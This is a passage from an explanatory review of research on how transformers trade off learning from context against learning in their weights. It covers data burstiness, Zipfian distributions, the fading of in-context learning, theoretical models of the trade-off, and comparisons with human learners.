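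With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context scores varied much more, and with up to 32 examples their averages ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. Fine-tuning did better in most models, though three models with about 7 billion parameters did almost as well in context. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols and did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining.

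Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the researchers changed between one and five grammar rules after the model had learned the original language. Both modes did well only on the version closest to the original. These similar results don't show that the two modes are equally good at drawing conclusions. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle's teacher was Plato, but nothing in the original language implies that "1 2 3" will become "1 3 2". In another test, on English sentence pairs, fine-tuning also did better on genres that weren't in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues caution that some models may have seen that dataset before.

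They also measured how similar the two modes' inductive biases were by checking whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict in both. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew, so the biases became less alike as the modes learned the language better. This measure can show that the biases differ, but not which patterns each mode relies on.

### Why the answers differ

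Limits on storage might seem to explain some of these results. Chlon and Huang (2026) describe these limits in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. Context can hold only what fits in the model's input window. Fine-tuning has no such window, but if it changes *P* parameters stored at *b* bits each, they can hold at most *b* × *P* bits about the new data. For example, one million parameters at 16 bits each could hold at most 16 million bits, or two megabytes. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, new information shares this space with everything the model learned before.

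These limits matter for large collections of documents, but they don't explain the reversal failure. The reasoning model in the 2026 follow-up could often recall a celebrity's description from the name, so the fact was in its weights, but it had trouble recalling the name from the description.

The kind of inference required explains more. In the ranking task, a model can answer the training questions by giving each item a single value, and the same values answer the questions about distant pairs. Training also included both orders of each neighboring pair, so the models never had to infer the reverse of a comparison. In the celebrity task, a link from name to description is enough for training but doesn't answer the test questions. Weights seem to generalize well when a simple solution to the training task also answers the new question. This could also apply to the rule-based small transformers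 of 2022, since the feature that determined the label in training also determined it in the test.

The amount and type of training differed too. The small ranking models started from random weights and saw about 1.8 million queries on one ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash already had broad knowledge, and its fine-tuning covered at most about 16,000 examples, counting repeats. Long training on one narrow task may organize a whole network around it, while brief fine-tuning may only add specific associations. None of the three studies varied training separately from the other differences.

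Earlier training also affects how well a model uses its context. The small ranking models had been trained on a task that they could solve by copying, and regression training was enough to change their approach. A large language model is trained on text that rewards many kinds of inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggests that the amount of such training matters. Models trained from scratch almost never identified grandfathers correctly in families they hadn't seen, but with twice as much training data they were right 47.6 percent of the time.

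Suitable practice can also improve learning in the weights. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) first trained models on the code of some functions together with examples of what the functions do, then on the code of new functions without examples. The models could run some of the new functions from memory, and training on one piece of code could be as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples. The models were still more reliable when the code was in their context.

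## What makes a model rely on context or on weights?

In the ranking experiments, the training data allowed only one mode to work. Ordinary text often allows both, because a fact stored in a model's weights may also appear earlier in its input. Which mode the model relies on depends on the training data and on how long training lasts.

### Properties of the training data

Chan's work on this question dates from May 2022, five months before the paper on rules and exemplars. Researchers already knew that large language models could learn in context, although nobody had designed their training for that purpose. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the statistics of language could explain this ability.

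Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot sequences of eight image-label pairs and a query. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times in the context, so a model could either copy the label from there or recall it from its weights. Another character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label wasn't enough. Copying and recall gave the same answer on these sequences, so the researchers needed a separate Omniglot test for each.

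They varied four properties of the data, each with a counterpart in language.

| Property | Change to the training data | Counterpart in language |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | a larger share of bursty sequences | a name that recurs in one article and is rare elsewhere |
| Many rare classes | 100 to 1,600 characters, then 12,800 | a large vocabulary |
| Several labels per class | a character's label varies between sequences but not within one | a word with several meanings, such as "bank" |
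| Variation within a class | from one fixed image per character to 20 people's drawings | different words for the same thing |

Each change increased in-context learning, mostly at the expense of in-weights learning. With more characters, each one appears less often in training, but that doesn't fully explain the effect. Even after the same number of exposures per character, the model trained on 1,600 characters had memorized less. To reach 12,800 characters, the researchers rotated and flipped the images. Some characters are symmetrical, so the same shape could have several labels, which may have added to the effect. Variation within a class makes characters harder to recognize, so the researchers were surprised that it increased in-context learning. It hindered in-weights learning more than in-context learning.

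The model's architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never learned in context when trained on the same kind of data.

None of these models was good at both modes, although large language models clearly are. Chan and her co-authors suspected that the reason was the uneven frequency of words. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of a class depends on its rank *x*, from most to least common:

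frequency of class *x* ∝ 1 / *x*^α

With an exponent α of 0, all classes are equally common. With an exponent of 1, the second class is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common. Among 12,800 classes, the ten most common would then account for about 29 percent of all draws. Models trained with this exponent recalled the labels of the ten most common characters from their weights and also learned new characters from context. In-weights accuracy on the rare characters stayed at chance with every exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how a model is trained.

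### In-context learning can fade

The 2022 models were trained for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan (joint first author) and colleagues trained similar models for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning emerged, peaked and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the change.

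The 2022 experiments had already shown some fading when part of the training data was not bursty. That fading was easier to explain, because the context in non-bursty sequences usually didn't contain the answer to the query. In the 2023 experiments, every training sequence contained the query's character, so a model could have relied on context indefinitely.

Making the models deeper did not prevent the fading. Having more characters slowed it, and this mattered more than having more drawings of each. The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and the other with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. In-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and made the decline gentler. The coexistence found in 2022 may therefore have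 depended partly on when training stopped.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. At a suitable strength, it kept in-context learning from fading throughout training, but the models did little or no in-weights learning. The penalty also helped when applied only to the image encoder or only to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that the two kinds of learning compete for space in the network.

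They did not test large language models, but they suggested that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language may delay the fading, which could explain why nobody had reported it in such models.

### A strategy that combines weights and context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, including Chan as joint senior author, examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. They reproduced this fading in a two-layer transformer whose context held only two image-label pairs, one of which matched the query's character.

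Their label-flip test shows whether a model relies on its context or its weights when the two conflict. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The test context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model must then label X. A model that relies on the context answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24. The share of answers that followed the context peaked early in training and later fell to zero.

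However, the model had not switched to pure in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the context, the model gave that label only 0.08 percent of the time. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning: the weights determine which label belongs to the query, but the label must also appear in the context. The original in-weights test leaves the label out, so it largely fails to detect this strategy.

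Both strategies use the same label-copying attention heads in the second layer. During in-context learning, these heads belong to an induction circuit, in which the first-layer heads at each label attend to the image before it. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. The second layer can then pick out the label that belongs to the query, whichever image comes before it.

To check this, the researchers took copies of the model saved at different points in training and replaced their second-layer weights with the final ones. All but the earliest copies behaved almost as before, so changes in the second layer could not explain the switch. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at a given point in training, the model's behavior stopped changing.

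The shared heads also help explain why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model learned very slowly, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it second-layer weights from a model that had finished training on the usual data. Those weights might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers also tried weights from a model trained only on the context-constrained task. These helped too, but only if taken midway through training, after about 10 million to 32 million sequences. A model that had fully learned the context-constrained strategy no longer acquired in-context learning when it moved to the usual data. The two strategies therefore both help and compete with each other, which the researchers call "coopetition".

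They captured this in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is:

loss = (error of in-context strategy + μ) × error of context-constrained strategy + penalty for using both

The two strategies share some components, and the model learns the in-context strategy faster because the component unique to it is smaller. If μ is zero, eliminating either strategy's error brings the product to zero, so the model learns the in-context strategy and keeps it. If μ is above zero, only eliminating the slower strategy's error brings the product to zero, so the model learns the in-context strategy first and later replaces it with the slower one.

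This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the competing strategy. Normally, the context contains a different drawing of the query's character, which makes matching imprecise. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in the larger, 12-layer setup from 2023. A repeated word in text is usually an exact copy, which may be another reason language models keep learning in context.

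### Stable and changing environments

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025; revised 2026) compares the two modes to two ways organisms adapt. Genetic evolution changes a population over many generations and suits conditions that stay the same. Plasticity lets one set of genes produce different traits. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals that predators release. Plasticity is useful when conditions change, provided there are reliable cues.

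For a transformer, environmental stability means how little the task changes from one training step to the next. Cue reliability means how accurately the context reveals the current task. The researchers varied both in two tasks:

- In the sine-wave task, the context gave ten points on a wave, and the model had to predict another point. The wave could change between training steps, and the points could be noisy.
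- In the character task, each of 1,623 Omniglot characters had a label of 0 or 1, which could flip between steps. The context showed two labeled characters, one of them matching the query, but the labels could be wrong.

To see which mode a model relied on, they gave it a context from a different task than the current one, so that context and weights implied different answers. They then measured the model's error relative to each answer:

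preference for context = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

E_ICL is the model's squared error relative to the answer implied by the context, and E_IWL is its squared error relative to the answer implied by the current training task. The score is E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL), so a score near 1 means that the model relies on context, and a score near 0 means that it relies on its weights. For example, if the context implies 1, the training task implies 0 and the model predicts 0.8, then E_ICL is 0.04, E_IWL is 0.64 and the score is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

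After 50,000 steps, models generally relied on their weights in stable environments and on context in changing environments with reliable cues. (One subheading in the paper mistakenly reverses the effect of stability.) In the character task, however, models kept relying on context when the labels in it were always correct, even if those labels never changed. In biology, plasticity tends to disappear when it is no longer needed, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorizing the characters may be too hard. The training may also have been too short, since the longest runs in the 2023 study of fading had a thousand times as many steps.

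With fixed character labels, models relied on context first and gradually shifted toward their weights. With moderately stable sine waves, they relied on their weights first and on context later. Ku and colleagues explain the difference in order by how hard each mode is to learn, which they measured by adding up the loss over a whole training run. Matching two characters is easier than memorizing 1,623 labels. For sine waves, storing one approximate curve is easier than learning a procedure that fits a new curve to ten points.

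They tested this explanation by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made them easier to memorize. Seeing every character at least once takes about 12,900 random draws on average with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100. With 1,623, models relied more on context throughout training. With 100, they relied more on their weights at first, with a score below 0.2, and switched to context later. Because the order changed within a single task, this is good evidence that how hard each strategy is to learn matters. The labels in this experiment were very stable, but each still flipped about 25 times on average during training. Stored labels therefore kept going out of date, which may explain the later switch.

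Ku and colleagues compare in-weights and in-context learning to genes and plasticity in terms of what each is good for, and do not claim that the mechanisms are alike. Gradient descent adjusts a single network directly from its errors, without a population or natural selection. In-context learning also persists in a perfectly stable environment, which shows that predictions from biology can fail.

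### Theories of the trade-off

Bryan Chan, a different researcher, and co-authors developed a theory in which the model chooses whichever mode has the lower expected error on each input. In Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, the extra error of the best in-weights predictor after *N* examples of an input, with *C* possible labels, is roughly:

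(*C* − 1) / 2 × ln(*N*) / *N*

With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after ten examples and 0.03 after a thousand. The in-context predictor's error depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains, and more training cannot reduce it below a certain minimum. With eight labels in the context, half of them irrelevant, the paper's bounds put it between about 0.13 and 0.70 for the constants used there. Context is therefore better for rare inputs and weights for common ones, as in the Zipfian experiments. In-context learning fades as rare inputs accumulate examples. The theory doesn't fully explain the fading observed in 2023, because both modes could in principle solve that task perfectly.

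Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Gemini Nano 1, on eight questions about where people live. When the prompt named a different city from the one in the fine-tuning data, the original model always gave the prompt's city, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. This shows that stored facts can override the context after targeted training, but not that a language model's general ability to learn in context fades during long pretraining.

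Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order of the strategies as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Their memorizing strategy assumes that each sequence comes from a task seen in training, while their generalizing strategy allows for any task of the same kind. The balance between them after *N* training steps is:

log odds of memorizing = *c* × *N*^(1 − *a*) × accuracy advantage − complexity cost

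Here *c* and *a* are constants fitted to the model's behavior. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and favors the generalizing strategy. Memorizing is more accurate on the training tasks, and this advantage matters more as *N* grows. The model switches to memorizing when the two terms are equal. If *a* were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty would make the switch take four times as long. This is why the time until generalization fades grows faster than the number of tasks. If the two strategies make almost the same predictions, generalization may never fade.

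With only three fitted constants, the theory closely matched the transformers' predictions in three kinds of task. But it uses a crude measure of a strategy's complexity, the size of its code and data after file compression. The theory also assumes that strategies only compete, so it doesn't explain why in-context learning emerged faster in the 2025 experiments when the context-constrained strategy was also available.

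The effect of model size is less clear. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorization in models with wider feed-forward layers, while Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted longer in models with wider embeddings, the lists of numbers that carry information between layers. Extra capacity may therefore favor reliance on context or on weights, depending on where it is added.

### The same trade-off in people

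Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave transformers and 530 people a similar task. Participants saw a ring of alternating images and numbers and had to give the number that belonged to a query image. They could memorize the answer for each image or discover that it was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring.

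When all images were equally common in training, participants scored 85.7 percent on new images, which required the rule, and 7.3 percent when they had to answer from memory. With a highly skewed distribution (an exponent of 4), they scored 17 percent on new images and 97.4 percent from memory. The shift from the rule to memory came at an exponent of about 1, as it did in transformers. A balanced mix of repeated and varied examples let both people and transformers use both strategies, but only people benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training.

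Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, propose that the trade-off arises because a model makes fewer errors when in-context learning succeeds, so training changes its weights less. They tested this by partly blocking a transformer's attention to the examples in its context. The model then learned more slowly and was worse at applying rules to new cases, but it remembered more once the context was removed. People similarly learn more slowly but retain more when they have to keep more items in working memory.

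This explanation is compatible with the slow fading of in-context learning. A model can choose the right label every time and still give it a probability below 1. The remaining loss continues to change the weights, so in-weights learning can keep growing long after the model has stopped making mistakes.
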